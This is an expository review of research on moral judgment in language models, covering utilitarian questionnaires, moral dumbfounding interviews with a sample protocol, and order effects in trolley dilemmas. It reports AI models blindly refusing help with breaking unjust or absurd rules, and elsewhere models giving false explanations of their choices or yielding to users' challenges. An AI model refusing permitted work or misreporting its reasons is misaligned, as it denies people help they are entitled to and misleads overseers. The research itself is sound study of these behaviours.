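The word "utilitarian" is also a problem. Kahane, who criticised the evidence for Greene's theory, objects that accepting a sacrifice is not the same as having impartial concern for others. Utilitarians hold that everyone's well-being counts equally, including that of distant strangers, and that the only aim should be to increase the total. Someone with this view would be willing to harm one person to benefit several, but people can be willing to do so for other reasons. Someone who pushes the man because his death doesn't bother them gives the utilitarian verdict without the impartial concern that is supposed to justify it.

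Kahane and colleagues built the distinction into the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire published in 2018. Four of its nine statements concern instrumental harm, such as whether innocent people must sometimes die if this saves more lives overall. The other five concern impartial beneficence, such as whether it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could do a great deal of good for others. Respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 7, and each part gets its own average.

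In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave the questionnaire to 15 models. To reduce the influence of wording, they used six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and ran each statement ten times with each version. The models wrote a chain of thought before answering. The human averages come from 282 people in the original study.

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
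|---|---|---|
| People | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |

The researchers discarded five of the 30 averages because the answers behind them varied too much. Ten of the 14 models with a usable score for impartial beneficence scored significantly higher than people, and nine of the 11 with a usable score for instrumental harm scored significantly lower. Most models therefore agreed with one part of utilitarianism more than people did and rejected the other more strongly. This pattern matched none of the moral theories whose supporters had taken the questionnaire.

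Several of the most capable models were exceptions on beneficence. GPT-4 scored the same as people, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower. The finding that models favour impartial beneficence comes largely from smaller models, some of which may tend to agree with any high-minded statement. Models of different sizes were more consistent in rejecting instrumental harm. Marraffini and colleagues got similar results when they gave nine of the models 90 new statements, which GPT-4 had drafted and three experts had checked. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

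The results show that a model's answer to the footbridge dilemma does not establish whether it has impartial concern for others. A model that refuses to push the man can reject any deliberate killing and still endorse giving away spare money. The dilemma measures, at most, willingness to cause instrumental harm, so a model that agrees to push him may still lack impartial concern.

Even this narrower reading needs care, since a model's agreement with a general statement may not match its verdict on a specific case. GPT-4 averaged only 2.04 on instrumental harm, yet in the experiment by Engel and colleagues it chose to take the healthy patient's organs every time. The two teams used different prompts, and the added sentence about a lever may explain some of the conflict. But if the wording can matter that much, neither result can safely be used to predict the other.

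Calling a model utilitarian requires evidence from several kinds of case. Its verdicts should depend on the number of lives at stake and stay the same when only personal force or the use of someone as a means changes. It should also favour strangers' interests when nobody has to die, as in decisions about money. Gemini 2.5 Pro met part of this standard by giving the same verdict on the switch and the footbridge. Neuman and colleagues also asked it to divide $100 with another player, who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. It offered $57, more than any other model, but its stated reason was to make acceptance as likely as possible, and a selfish player could have given the same reason.

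## Running the moral dumbfounding interview

A dumbfounding interview begins after the participant gives a verdict. The interviewer rebuts each reason the participant offers and records whether the participant keeps the verdict after running out of reasons. A language model may never run out, because it can produce a reason whether or not a good one is available, as PaLM 2 did when it gave false explanations of its Moral Machine choices.

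### The original interview

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, gave students at the University of Virginia five tasks. Two were stories about taboo acts, written so that the acts were harmless. In one, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once in secret, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and feel closer afterwards. In the other, a woman who works in a pathology lab cooks and eats a piece of a donated corpse. Two more tasks asked participants to drink juice after a sterilised cockroach had been in it, and to sell their soul to the experimenter for two dollars, on a form stating that the contract was not binding. The last task was a control, the Heinz dilemma, about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife.

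The experimenter asked whether the act was wrong, or whether the participant would do it, and noted the answer and the reasons. Then the experimenter argued against the participant's position. If someone mentioned inbreeding, the experimenter pointed out that the siblings had used contraception. If someone called the act disgusting, the experimenter replied that this did not make it wrong. After each task, participants rated how confused, irritated and confident they were, and how much they had relied on reasoning or gut feeling.

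At first, 20% of participants said what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32% did. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, treat the other 68% as the study's implied rate of dumbfounding. That figure includes everyone who kept a negative verdict, with or without a reason. The doctoral thesis *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* notes that the original researchers never said how many people they classed as dumbfounded. Their final sample was 30 people, and the study was not peer-reviewed.

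The comparison with the Heinz control is more informative than the 68%. Participants said things like "It's just wrong" more often about the incest story than about Heinz, and they admitted more often that they couldn't explain themselves in the incest, cannibalism and soul tasks. A set of lecture notes, also called *Moral Dumbfounding*, stresses this control, which later studies have often left out. The notes also mention a second experiment, which the original manuscript does not report in full. Participants who had to do an attention task during the interview were dumbfounded more often, but their verdicts stayed the same. That fits Haidt's view that people look for reasons after reaching a verdict.

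### Did the participants really have no reasons?

Royzman and colleagues suspected that many participants did have reasons and that the interview discouraged them from stating those reasons. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable they found parts of Julie and Mark's story, from 0 to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to the claim that the two would keep the secret, 25 to the claim that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or people close to them.

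The researchers then interviewed 28 other students, 21 of whom condemned the act. None of the 21 changed their verdict, and 15 chose a statement saying that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. By the usual signs, most were dumbfounded. Yet when the interviewer asked directly, all 21 said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. Seventeen had also given reasons that would apply even if the act caused no harm, such as that it could have caused harm or that incest is wrong in itself. Most of these 17 withdrew at least one such reason after hearing that no harm had occurred or would occur. When the interviewer later pointed out such inconsistencies, the participants involved agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressured to withdraw them, or thought they had to answer as if the act were harmless.

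In a third study, the researchers surveyed 53 students over several weeks. They counted a student as having no reason to condemn the act only if the student believed both that it was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only when somebody gets hurt. Fourteen students met both conditions, and four of them had condemned the act. In follow-up interviews, one of the four changed her verdict and another gave up the principle about harm. A third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The last kept his verdict without resolving the contradiction, so the dumbfounding rate was 1 in 53.

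In *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), McHugh, McGann and colleagues replied that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire does not show that a verdict is based on it. Someone who already condemns incest will readily agree with a principle that supports the condemnation. They also pointed out that four of the 53 students counted as dumbfounded before the follow-up interviews, which pressed students to be consistent. In their first study, they ruled out dumbfounding only if participants had both written a reason in their own words and later endorsed it. Their second study also checked whether people applied reasons about harm consistently in other situations. Few did, and under these stricter rules some participants again counted as dumbfounded.

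*A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) also defends the participants. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something wrong because driving drunk is dangerous, and people may judge Julie and Mark in the same way. In a version where the two are cousins, people who thought harm had been more likely also judged the act more harshly, with a correlation of 0.64. In a second sample, this correlation was 0.61, and the correlation between disgust and the verdict was 0.80. These correlations don't show whether the belief or the disgust came before the verdict. When a further experiment drew people's attention to harms that could have happened, their verdicts became harsher, so thinking about risk can have some effect.

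Dumbfounding probably occurs in people, but at a much lower rate than the 68% figure. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) moved the procedure to a computer, and 20% of participants in one study and 16% in another admitted to having no reason. Counting unsupported declarations such as "It's just wrong" raised the rates to 32% and 24%. Whether to count them is disputed, because Royzman and colleagues regard them as badly worded principles. The choice of story matters too. Guglielmo notes that most of the stories involve disgust, which people find harder to justify than anger.

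The procedure has since become more standardised. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used it with samples from China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. Participants rated an act from 1 (morally wrong) to 7 (morally right) and then read three counterarguments. After each one, they said whether they still thought the act was wrong and whether they had a reason. Finally, they chose one of three answers: nothing was wrong with the act, it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or it was wrong and they could give a valid reason. Only the second answer counted as dumbfounding. In the samples from India and from the Middle East and North Africa, the footbridge case produced more dumbfounding than the incest or cannibalism cases did.

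### GPT-4 and the chicken

Few researchers have tried anything like this interview on language models. Bonnay and Enguehard (2024), in *The moral reasoning of LLMs*, gave GPT-4 seven scenarios, mostly from Haidt's work. In one, a man has sex with a dead chicken and then cooks and eats it. In others, a woman cleans her bathroom with a cut-up flag, a family eats its dog after a car kills it, and a son breaks a promise to visit his mother's grave. The researchers told GPT-4 to answer as a graduate student taking part in a study, rate how wrong each act was from 0 to 100, and justify the rating.

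GPT-4's scores correlated strongly with human condemnation, measured as the percentage of people who thought someone should stop the act. The scores were higher than these percentages, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 was stricter, because a person can find an act very wrong and still think that nobody should interfere.

Bonnay and Enguehard then gave GPT-4 an argument against each of its assessments and asked for a new score, which always moved in the direction of the argument. When told that the man with the chicken harmed nobody, GPT-4 lowered its score from 95 to 89. Its first justification already said that the act did not directly harm another person, so the argument added little. The six-point drop could reflect a real reassessment of how much the lack of a victim matters, or just a tendency to move the score toward any objection. Both justifications also mentioned food poisoning,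 although the man cooks the chicken before he eats it.

In the last task, GPT-4 played a sociologist, read only the justifications and predicted the score that went with each. Its predictions correlated highly with the real scores, which Bonnay and Enguehard take as evidence that its reasons and verdicts are coherent. But the second justification in the chicken case mentions keeping "a very high score", which reveals much of the answer. A reader could also guess the score from a good rationalization, so the result can't show that the reasons produced the verdict.

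GPT-4 always gave a justification, but the prompt had asked for one. The test challenged it with one argument per scenario and gave it no option to say that it had no reason. The test shows that GPT-4 adjusted its scores when challenged, but not what it would do if it had no reasons left.

### What predicts a model's condemnation

The preprint *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* covers the newer models GPT-4o, o1-preview (an early OpenAI reasoning model), and GPT-5. The models' verdicts on harmless taboo acts were similar to people's but slightly more lenient, and the models were less inclined to favor stopping the acts. Their judgments of how bothersome an act was predicted their judgments of how wrong it was, but their judgments of harm did not. Haidt's interviews found the same pattern in people.

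This doesn't mean that the models' verdicts come from a feeling. A person can answer the question about being bothered by predicting their own reaction. A model may answer it from the same associations in its training text that lead it to call the act wrong, and the two answers would then agree without either causing the other. The stories are also written to contain no harm. If a model accepts this, it will give every story a low harm rating, and those ratings will vary too little to predict its verdicts.

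*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gives some support to this second explanation. Its stories included cruelty and cheating as well as purity violations, so harm varied much more between them. Steering models towards disgust made them condemn the acts more strongly, but their condemnation still depended largely on perceived harm, particularly in thinking models. Perceived harm may therefore affect models' judgments in general, except when the stories rule out harm.

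Other studies use the stories without the interview. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, includes a man who has sex with a frozen chicken, but asks only how serious the violation is. The direct evidence on dumbfounding in models therefore comes mainly from a set of 2024 workshop slides and one preprint, and neither reports a dumbfounding rate among its main results.

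### Why a model may never look dumbfounded

People become dumbfounded partly because talking to an interviewer is hard. They have to think of a reason on the spot and may feel embarrassed when the interviewer rejects it. Some give up because they want to seem cooperative or are tired of the conversation. These difficulties don't hinder a language model. Its training text contains centuries of arguments against incest and cannibalism, and post-training usually rewards answers that include an explanation.

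*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, proposes the term "moral ventriloquism" for a related problem. It hypothesizes that post-training teaches models to sound like mature moral reasoners without the development that leads people to reason that way. Some models gave sophisticated justifications for choices that fitted much cruder reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, the quality of a model's reasons is weak evidence of whether its verdict depends on them.

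If a model admits it has no reason for its verdict, that doesn't prove it is morally dumbfounded. Julie and Mark's story is famous, and so is the answer "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". A model could repeat that answer because it often follows the story in its training text. It could also abandon its verdict just to agree with the user, which would look like openness to argument.

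A researcher therefore needs signs of dumbfounding other than confusion. One possible sign is a reason that contradicts the story, such as a risk of pregnancy when both siblings used contraception. Another is a new reason after every rebuttal while the verdict stays the same, but this is ambiguous because someone with several good reasons would respond the same way. The best evidence would be a model keeping its verdict after withdrawing every reason it gave, provided that the same model changes its verdict on an ordinary story after withdrawing its reasons.

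### A sample protocol

The protocol below adapts the standardised human procedure. It uses a new story, because a model will probably recognise Julie and Mark.

> A man leaves his ashes to his daughter and writes in his will that she may do whatever she likes with them. Alone at home, she stirs a pinch into a cup of tea and drinks it out of curiosity. The ashes are sterile and do her no harm. She has no regrets, never does it again and never tells anyone.

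1. Ask the model to rate the act from 1 (morally wrong) to 7 (morally right), with 4 as neutral. Then ask for every reason the rating depends on. End the run here if the rating is 4 or higher.
2. Answer each reason with a prepared reply that uses only facts from the story. For instance, if the model says that the daughter disrespected her father's wishes, reply that his will allowed it. After each reply, ask for a new rating and any further reasons. Stop after three rounds.
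3. Ask the model to suppose that none of its reasons applies, and to rate the act again.
4. Offer the three final answers from the human procedure in random order. If the model claims to have a valid reason, ask for it.
5. In separate conversations, ask whether the model believes that the act harmed nobody and carried no serious risk. Also ask it to judge a different story to which its main reason should apply. If it objected to any use of human remains for curiosity's sake, the story could be about a museum visitor who pays to look at a mummy.

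The belief question in the last step comes from Royzman and colleagues, and the consistency check comes from McHugh and colleagues. A reason counts as valid if it fits the facts of the story, holds up against the replies, does more than repeat that the act is wrong, and leads the model to a similar verdict on the second story. If the model usually denies that the act was harmless and free of risk, its reasons about harm can still count as valid even if they contradict the story. Two people should apply these rules independently, without knowing which model wrote the answers.

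| Result of a run | Final rating (step 3) | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Changed verdict | 4 or higher | Any |
| Reasoned verdict | Below 4 | At least one valid reason |
| Open dumbfounding | Below 4 | The model admits that it has none |
| Hidden dumbfounding | Below 4 | The model claims to have one, but none is valid |

The percentages should be calculated only from runs in which the model condemned the act at the start. The interview also needs two controls. The first is a story without a taboo, such as one in which the daughter takes her brother's car without asking, and the interviewer replies that he had told her she could use it whenever she wanted. A model that still condemns her has trouble revising verdicts in general, so its answers about the ashes are weak evidence about taboos. The second control replaces a real reply with an irrelevant one, such as an objection that the tea was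 green. If the rating rises as much as it does after the real replies, the model is yielding to the challenge itself. Bonnay and Enguehard's test had no such control, so the drop from 95 to 89 is hard to interpret.

Suppose a model condemns the daughter in 100 runs about the ashes, and 3 of these end in open dumbfounding and 32 in hidden dumbfounding. In 100 similar runs about the car, 5 end in either kind. The dumbfounding rate is then 35% for the taboo story and 5% for the ordinary one, a difference of 30 percentage points. An interviewer who counted only admissions would have reported a rate of 3% for the taboo story.

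The rule for valid reasons is the weakest part of the protocol, because reasonable people disagree about when a reply has answered a reason. A model might cite the principle that nobody should consume human remains, whatever the dead person wanted. No fact in the story refutes that principle, and if the model applies it elsewhere, its verdict counts as reasoned under the protocol. Haidt might call the principle a rationalization, and the protocol can't rule that out, because a model can consistently apply a principle that didn't produce its original verdict. Testing whether written reasons cause a verdict requires different experiments.

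Human participants should do the same task in writing, since rates of dumbfounding differ between interviews and computer tasks. Even then, hidden dumbfounding is a new measure, and human studies that count only admitted dumbfounding would miss it. People, too, often rationalize well enough to avoid looking dumbfounded.

### Refusing to help is not a verdict

Watching whether a model will help with a taboo act can't replace the interview, because a model may help with acts it condemns. The dead-dog preprint tested GPT-5 in an agentic setting, where the model carries out tasks for a user. GPT-5 consistently condemned the taboo acts but often complied with direct requests to help with them. It always refused in a control scenario where the user openly stated a malicious purpose.

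The researchers see this gap between judgment and action as a serious limitation of the models. For harmless acts, the gap is at least partly defensible, just as a librarian can disapprove of a book and still lend it. GPT-5's refusals in the malicious case suggest that its decision to help depended more on whether there was a stated intention to do harm than on whether it disapproved of the act.

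Models can also refuse to help when the case for refusing is weak. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 configurations of recent models, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4, on 1,290 generated requests for help with breaking a rule. In most requests, the rule was unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or allowed a justified exception. A model screened the requests for ones where a reasonable person would see the problem at once, and GPT-5.4 classified the replies.

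The models failed to help in 75.4% of cases with a defective rule, including those where they offered sympathy or suggested legal channels but did not give the user what they had asked for. When the rule was fair, the models helped only 4.2% of the time, so they distinguished between good and bad rules to some extent. Many requests needed information that could be dangerous in other hands, but the models still refused 59.6% of the requests that did not need such information.

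In 56.5% of the refusals, the model had discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. Pattison and colleagues call the refusals blind because this reasoning did not seem to affect what the models did. Their percentages imply that models refused about 74% of the time when they discussed this question and 77% when they didn't. The 56.5% figure is probably too high, though, because human reviewers found such discussion less often than GPT-5.4 did. It also includes replies in which the model ended up defending the rule.

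These refusals resemble dumbfounding in that the response stays the same after the reasons for it have weakened. But dumbfounding requires a verdict that the act is wrong, and a model can refuse without reaching one. It may judge breaking the rule permissible and still decline because it can't check the user's story or because its developer trained it to be cautious. GPT-5.4 found that about 70% of the replies that did not help mentioned some other harm, such as legal trouble for the user, although reviewers thought GPT-5.4 also found such harms too often.

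A researcher could ask each model, in a separate conversation, whether it would be wrong for the user to break the rule. Models that answer "no" and still refuse to help have a policy about helping that differs from their moral verdict. Those that answer "yes" after conceding that the rule is indefensible would be candidates for the dumbfounding interview.

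## Testing for order effects

Researchers use "order effect" for two different things, and a test for one can't detect the other. A model might judge the switch case the same way whatever story came before it (no sequence-order effect) and still pick whichever answer is listed first (an option-order effect). To test for a sequence-order effect, researchers present two vignettes one after the other, while for an option-order effect they need only one vignette and rearrange its answer options.

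### How an earlier case changes people's verdicts

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch case from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Half also rated a push case, and the other half rated a version in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. The two cases appeared in random order.

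| Case | Average when judged first | Average when judged second | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

People rated diverting the trolley as slightly good when they judged it first and slightly bad when they judged it second, while their ratings of pushing hardly changed. As a result, 45% of people gave the two cases the same rating if they judged pushing first, compared with 24% if they judged diverting first.

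The order of the cases affected philosophers no less than other participants, including philosophers who knew the trolley problem, called themselves experts on it or said they already had a stable opinion. Half of all participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of the story, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest and were more likely to rate the two cases differently, but the order effect was just as large.

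The participants also said whether killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Among the non-philosophers, 60% of those who had judged the push case agreed, compared with 50% of those who had judged the trapdoor case. The principle applies equally to both cases, since the victim's body stops the trolley either way, so some people may have adopted it to justify a reaction to the physical contact. An earlier study by the same researchers had found that the order of the cases changed which principles philosophers endorsed, but this study did not replicate that result.

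### Why the effect runs mostly one way

Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, found the same one-sided effect in 162 people. They judged diverting the trolley less acceptable after the push case (*d* = 0.60), but the switch case did not affect their judgments of pushing. In opinion polls, order can affect both answers. In a 1997 Gallup poll described by Kang (2026) in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, 50% of people called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first and 57% when asked about him after Al Gore. Gore's figure fell from 68% when he came first to 60% when he came second, so the two ratings moved towards each other by similar amounts.

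One explanation of the trolley result is that emotion carries over from one case to the next. People who read the push case first still feel an aversion when they read the switch case. When the switch case comes first, calmly weighing the numbers does not overcome the aversion they then feel to pushing.

The other explanation is that reading the push case first changes which causal route readers attend to in the switch case. In the switch case, pulling the lever leads to the rescue by one route and to the worker's death by another, and readers normally attend to the first. In the push case, the only route to the rescue passes through the man's death, so readers who have just read it notice the route to the worker's death in the switch case. Reading the switch case first can't have the reverse effect, because the push case has no route to the rescue that avoids the death.

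Mihailov and colleagues tried to separate the explanations with less emotional stories. When a trapdoor replaced the push, the gap between the two cases still depended on their order, but neither case shifted clearly on its own. In another version, with teacups as the victims, people judged how acceptable it was to save five cups by diverting a toy train towards another cup, or by throwing another cup at a toy truck. Diverting became less acceptable after throwing (*d* = 0.45), and throwing became more acceptable after diverting (*d* = 0.27).

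Horror at a broken teacup seems unlikely to have caused this order effect. The causal explanation doesn't fit either, because it predicts an effect in one direction and this one ran in both. Mihailov and colleagues favour the causal explanation for cases about people and call the teacup result a puzzle, which seems fair.

A language model could show something like emotional carry-over whether or not it has emotions. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) placed emotional text unrelated to the moral question before scenarios from three existing tests. Models were less likely to favour helpful behaviour after negative text and more likely to after positive text, with shifts of over 30% in some cases. A model might therefore judge the switch case more harshly after the push case just because the push case is gruesome.

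### Judging cases separately and side by side

People can also reverse their ranking of two acts when they see both at once. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) compared killing one person directly to save many others with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the acts separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged them side by side. This is probably because the number of people saved is hard to evaluate without another number to compare it with, whereas direct killing looks bad on its own.

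The same thing could happen by accident in a test on a model. If the researcher puts both vignettes in a single message and asks for two verdicts, the model reads both before it judges either. The results of this side-by-side comparison don't belong in the same table as verdicts on vignettes presented one at a time.

### Running the sequence test on a model

The researcher sends the first vignette, waits for the verdict, and sends the second vignette in the same conversation. Half of the conversations begin with the switch case and half with the push case. Separate conversations can't show a sequence-order effect, because the model receives no trace of the other vignette. (Some chatbot websites carry notes from one conversation to the next, so any such memory feature should be off.)

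Each vignette also needs to run alone. A model judges the first vignette before it has seen the second, so its verdict should match the one it gives when that vignette runs alone. If the two differ by more than chance, something in the set-up is probably wrong, such as an instruction that mentions two cases. Another control puts an unrelated story about a killing before the switch case, to check whether any grim text would have the same effect. The results below are invented, with 200 conversations in each row.

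| Conversation | Accepts diverting | Accepts pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Switch only | 80% | – |
| Push only | – | 30% |
| Switch, then push | 80% | 28% |
| Push, then switch | 55% | 30% |
| Unrelated killing, then switch | 76% | – |

The sequence-order effect on each case is its acceptance rate when presented second minus its rate when presented alone. For the switch case this is 55 − 80 = −25 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. For the push case it is 28 − 30 = −2 points, which could be chance. The model therefore shows the same one-way pattern as humans, in which the push case lowers acceptance of the switch case but the switch case has little effect on the push case. Presenting an unrelated killing first lowered acceptance of the switch case by only 4 points, so most of the drop depends on the push story.

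#### Was it the story or the answer?

The drop could come from reading about the push or from the model's rejection of it. Suppose that in 200 push-first conversations, the model accepted pushing in 60 and rejected it in 140. It then accepted diverting in 48 of the 60 (80%) and 62 of the 140 (44%). In this example, reading the push story lowered acceptance of diverting only when the model had also rejected pushing.

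This comparison would be unreliable with people, because those who refuse to push may have been stricter all along. If a model answers in one word, the two groups of conversations differ only in which word was randomly sampled. If it also gives reasons, those differ too, and any of them could affect the second verdict.

Some models never accept pushing, so there is nothing to compare. The researcher can then write the first answer into the conversation as if the model had given it. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, did this with 22 open models and 3,600 pairs of yes-or-no questions on everyday topics, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong measured how much the first answer changed the log-odds of "yes" to the second question:

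coupling = log-odds(yes | first answer "yes") − log-odds(yes | first answer "no")

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". If a model answers "yes" to the second question 73% of the time after a "yes" to the first and 50% of the time after a "no", the coupling is about 1.

Armstrong also found a pattern in the models' internal activity through which the first answer affected the later one. Removing it eliminated at least 83% of the coupling in every model, while removing a random pattern usually made little difference. This is strong evidence that a model's earlier answer can itself change a later one, at least on these topics. But a "yes" didn't always make the next "yes" more likely, so we can't assume that a model's later answers will be consistent with its earlier ones. Few of the questions were moral, and none were sacrificial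 dilemmas. Forcing a "yes" from a model that would never give that answer also creates a conversation that no user would see.

#### Repetition and near-certain answers

A model might repeat its first answer some of the time without comparing the cases at all. Kang works out what this would look like. Suppose the model repeats its first answer with probability *r* and otherwise answers as if the second question stood alone. Then

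shift in the second verdict = *r* × (acceptance of the first case alone − acceptance of the second case alone)

With the invented rates of 80% for diverting and 30% for pushing, and *r* = 0.2, acceptance of diverting falls by 10 points when the push case comes first, and acceptance of pushing rises by 10 points when the switch case comes first. Simple repetition therefore shifts the answers to both cases, as in the Clinton–Gore poll, so it can't explain a model whose verdict changes only on the switch case.

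The model may also be repeating a word rather than a judgment. To check, the researcher can ask whether pushing is permissible and then whether diverting would be wrong. If the model answers "no" to the first question and then repeats the word, its second answer means that diverting is acceptable. If it repeats its disapproval instead, it will answer "yes" to the second question.

Near-certain answers are a more common obstacle. In 72 sets of human data, the share of people who gave different answers to two questions was almost the same whichever question came first. In the Clinton–Gore poll, it was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. Kang tried to test whether a small Qwen model shows the same regularity, but its answers were almost certain for 17 of 18 question pairs, and for 7 of 8 when it answered as a survey participant. This left little variation for question order to affect.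 The choice of answer labels also changed several of the results.

Order may still affect a model that accepts diverting in every run. If its probability of "yes" falls from 99.99% to 99.9%, the odds of "yes" drop tenfold, but 200 sampled answers would probably all be "yes" in both conditions. Log-odds would show the change if the company makes the probabilities available. Otherwise, a shift would be easier to detect with a rating scale or a less settled case, such as the loop.

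### What researchers have tested so far

No published study seems to closely replicate the switch–push experiment on a language model. The nearest test with matching human data is about evidence in criminal trials. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish cases and asked them to rate the likelihood that the defendant was guilty from 1 to 10. Each case had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, in either order. In an earlier experiment with the same cases, people gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating part came last.

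The order clearly affected GPT-4o's ratings and had a weaker effect on GPT-5.2's. Bessis and colleagues also tried prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful deliberation or explicit justification. Their effects were small and inconsistent, much as instructions to reflect had failed to help the philosophers. In some runs the models also rated guilt halfway through, which changed GPT-4o's final rating, though not in the way it changes people's. These results concern two halves of one case that both bear on the verdict, whereas the push case contains no evidence about the switch case.

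*Echoes of Deeds* (2026) comes closer to testing whether one moral case influences another. Eight models read an account of someone's past good or bad conduct before making a moral decision. Good conduct generally made them more likely to choose the moral option, and it had a larger effect than bad conduct in every model except one very small one, which barely responded to either. In people, by contrast, the harsher verdict carries over between trolley cases. Attributing the past conduct to a different person weakened the effect in four models, but the conduct still shifted the choices of three.

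#### One choice or many

In *TPvG*, Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026) compared a single moral decision with a series of them. They adapted a human experiment in which participants can keep money or spend it to reduce the electric shocks that another person receives. They gave eleven models five text versions of this choice. Two versions asked for one decision, with either a short or a detailed description. The other three asked for a decision on every trial, and the last also described how the other person's hand moved after each shock. The table shows the average amount of money kept, in pounds.

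| Version | All 11 models | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, short description | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One decision, detailed description | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Repeated decisions | 7.28 | 8.14 | 0.00 |
| Repeated decisions, more realistic setting | 7.31 | 10.00 | 0.00 |
| Repeated decisions with the other person's reactions | 4.86 | 3.19 | 0.00 |

Nine of the 11 models kept more money when they decided trial by trial than in the short one-off version. People also kept more in the repeated versions. Among those versions, people kept the least in the plainest one, while the models on average kept the least when they read about the other person's reactions.

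Zhang and colleagues did not test for order effects, because they did not reverse the order of anything. They also changed the question between formats. The one-off versions asked what the model would choose to do, while the repeated versions asked how much it would spend on the current trial. A model is likely to answer the first question with a statement of principle and the second with a number, and a middling number leaves it with a good deal of money. Zhang and colleagues have shown that a generous answer to a one-off vignette does not reliably predict what a model does over a series of choices. To find out whether the repetition itself matters, they would need to ask for an amount in both formats.

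### Swapping the answer options

An option-order effect can make a model appear to have a moral preference that it doesn't have. Oh and Demberg showed this by repeating Takemoto's Moral Machine experiment on a small Llama 2 model. With the original prompt and 50,000 dilemmas, they got almost the same results as Takemoto. After they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the model gave either an invalid answer or "(B)" almost every time, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

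A model that always picks the same label ignores the content of the dilemmas, so it should show no preferences. Oh and Demberg traced the problem to the program that generated the dilemmas. When the groups differed in size, "Case 1" spared the larger group about 75% of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" would spare the larger group in 75% of these dilemmas and the smaller group in 25%, which gives an AMCE of +0.50. Always answering "Case 2" would give −0.50. Other attributes were just as unbalanced, and the option that spared passengers always had the same label.

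Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set and tested more models. One version of OLMo, a small open model, chose "Case 2" in 99% of dilemmas, and most of its preferences were now close to zero. GPT-4 chose "Case 2" in 59% and "Case 1" in 33%. Larger models still had clear preferences on several attributes, though many of these preferences differed from those in the original study.

They then checked how often four open models changed their choice when only the dilemma's presentation changed. A model that judged by content alone would score 0% in the first three rows and 100% in the last.

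| | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels changed to (A) and (B) | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| Labels swapped, scenarios in place | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Scenarios swapped, labels in place | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Same choice in all 16 prompts | 0% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 12.6% |

The 16 prompts in the last row included other small changes, such as ending the instruction with a question mark. Oh and Demberg say that the Mistral model preferred a particular label, but its results look more like a preference for a position. If it had preferred the label "Case 1", swapping the labels would have changed which scenario it chose. Its choice changed in only 10% of dilemmas when the labels were swapped, compared with 78% when the order of the scenarios was swapped.

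They conclude that the earlier claims about the moral judgments of language models can't be upheld, and that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas. The first conclusion is convincing for the small models, but the second is too strong for Llama 3.1 70B. In dilemmas where the groups differed only in species, swapping the scenarios changed its choice about 4% of the time, compared with 76% when the groups differed only in gender. A respondent who strongly prefers humans to pets and doesn't care about gender would show much the same pattern. But swapping the labels in the species dilemmas changed the model's choice 54% of the time, so its preference for humans was stable only under some rearrangements. GPT-4 was included in the balanced test but not in these checks.

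### Counterbalancing

Counterbalancing means presenting each option equally often in each position, so that a habit of choosing one position can't favour either option overall. For a dilemma with two options, the researcher runs both orders. If the model chooses an option in a proportion *a* of runs when it comes first and *b* when it comes second, then

preference for the option = (*a* + *b*) / 2

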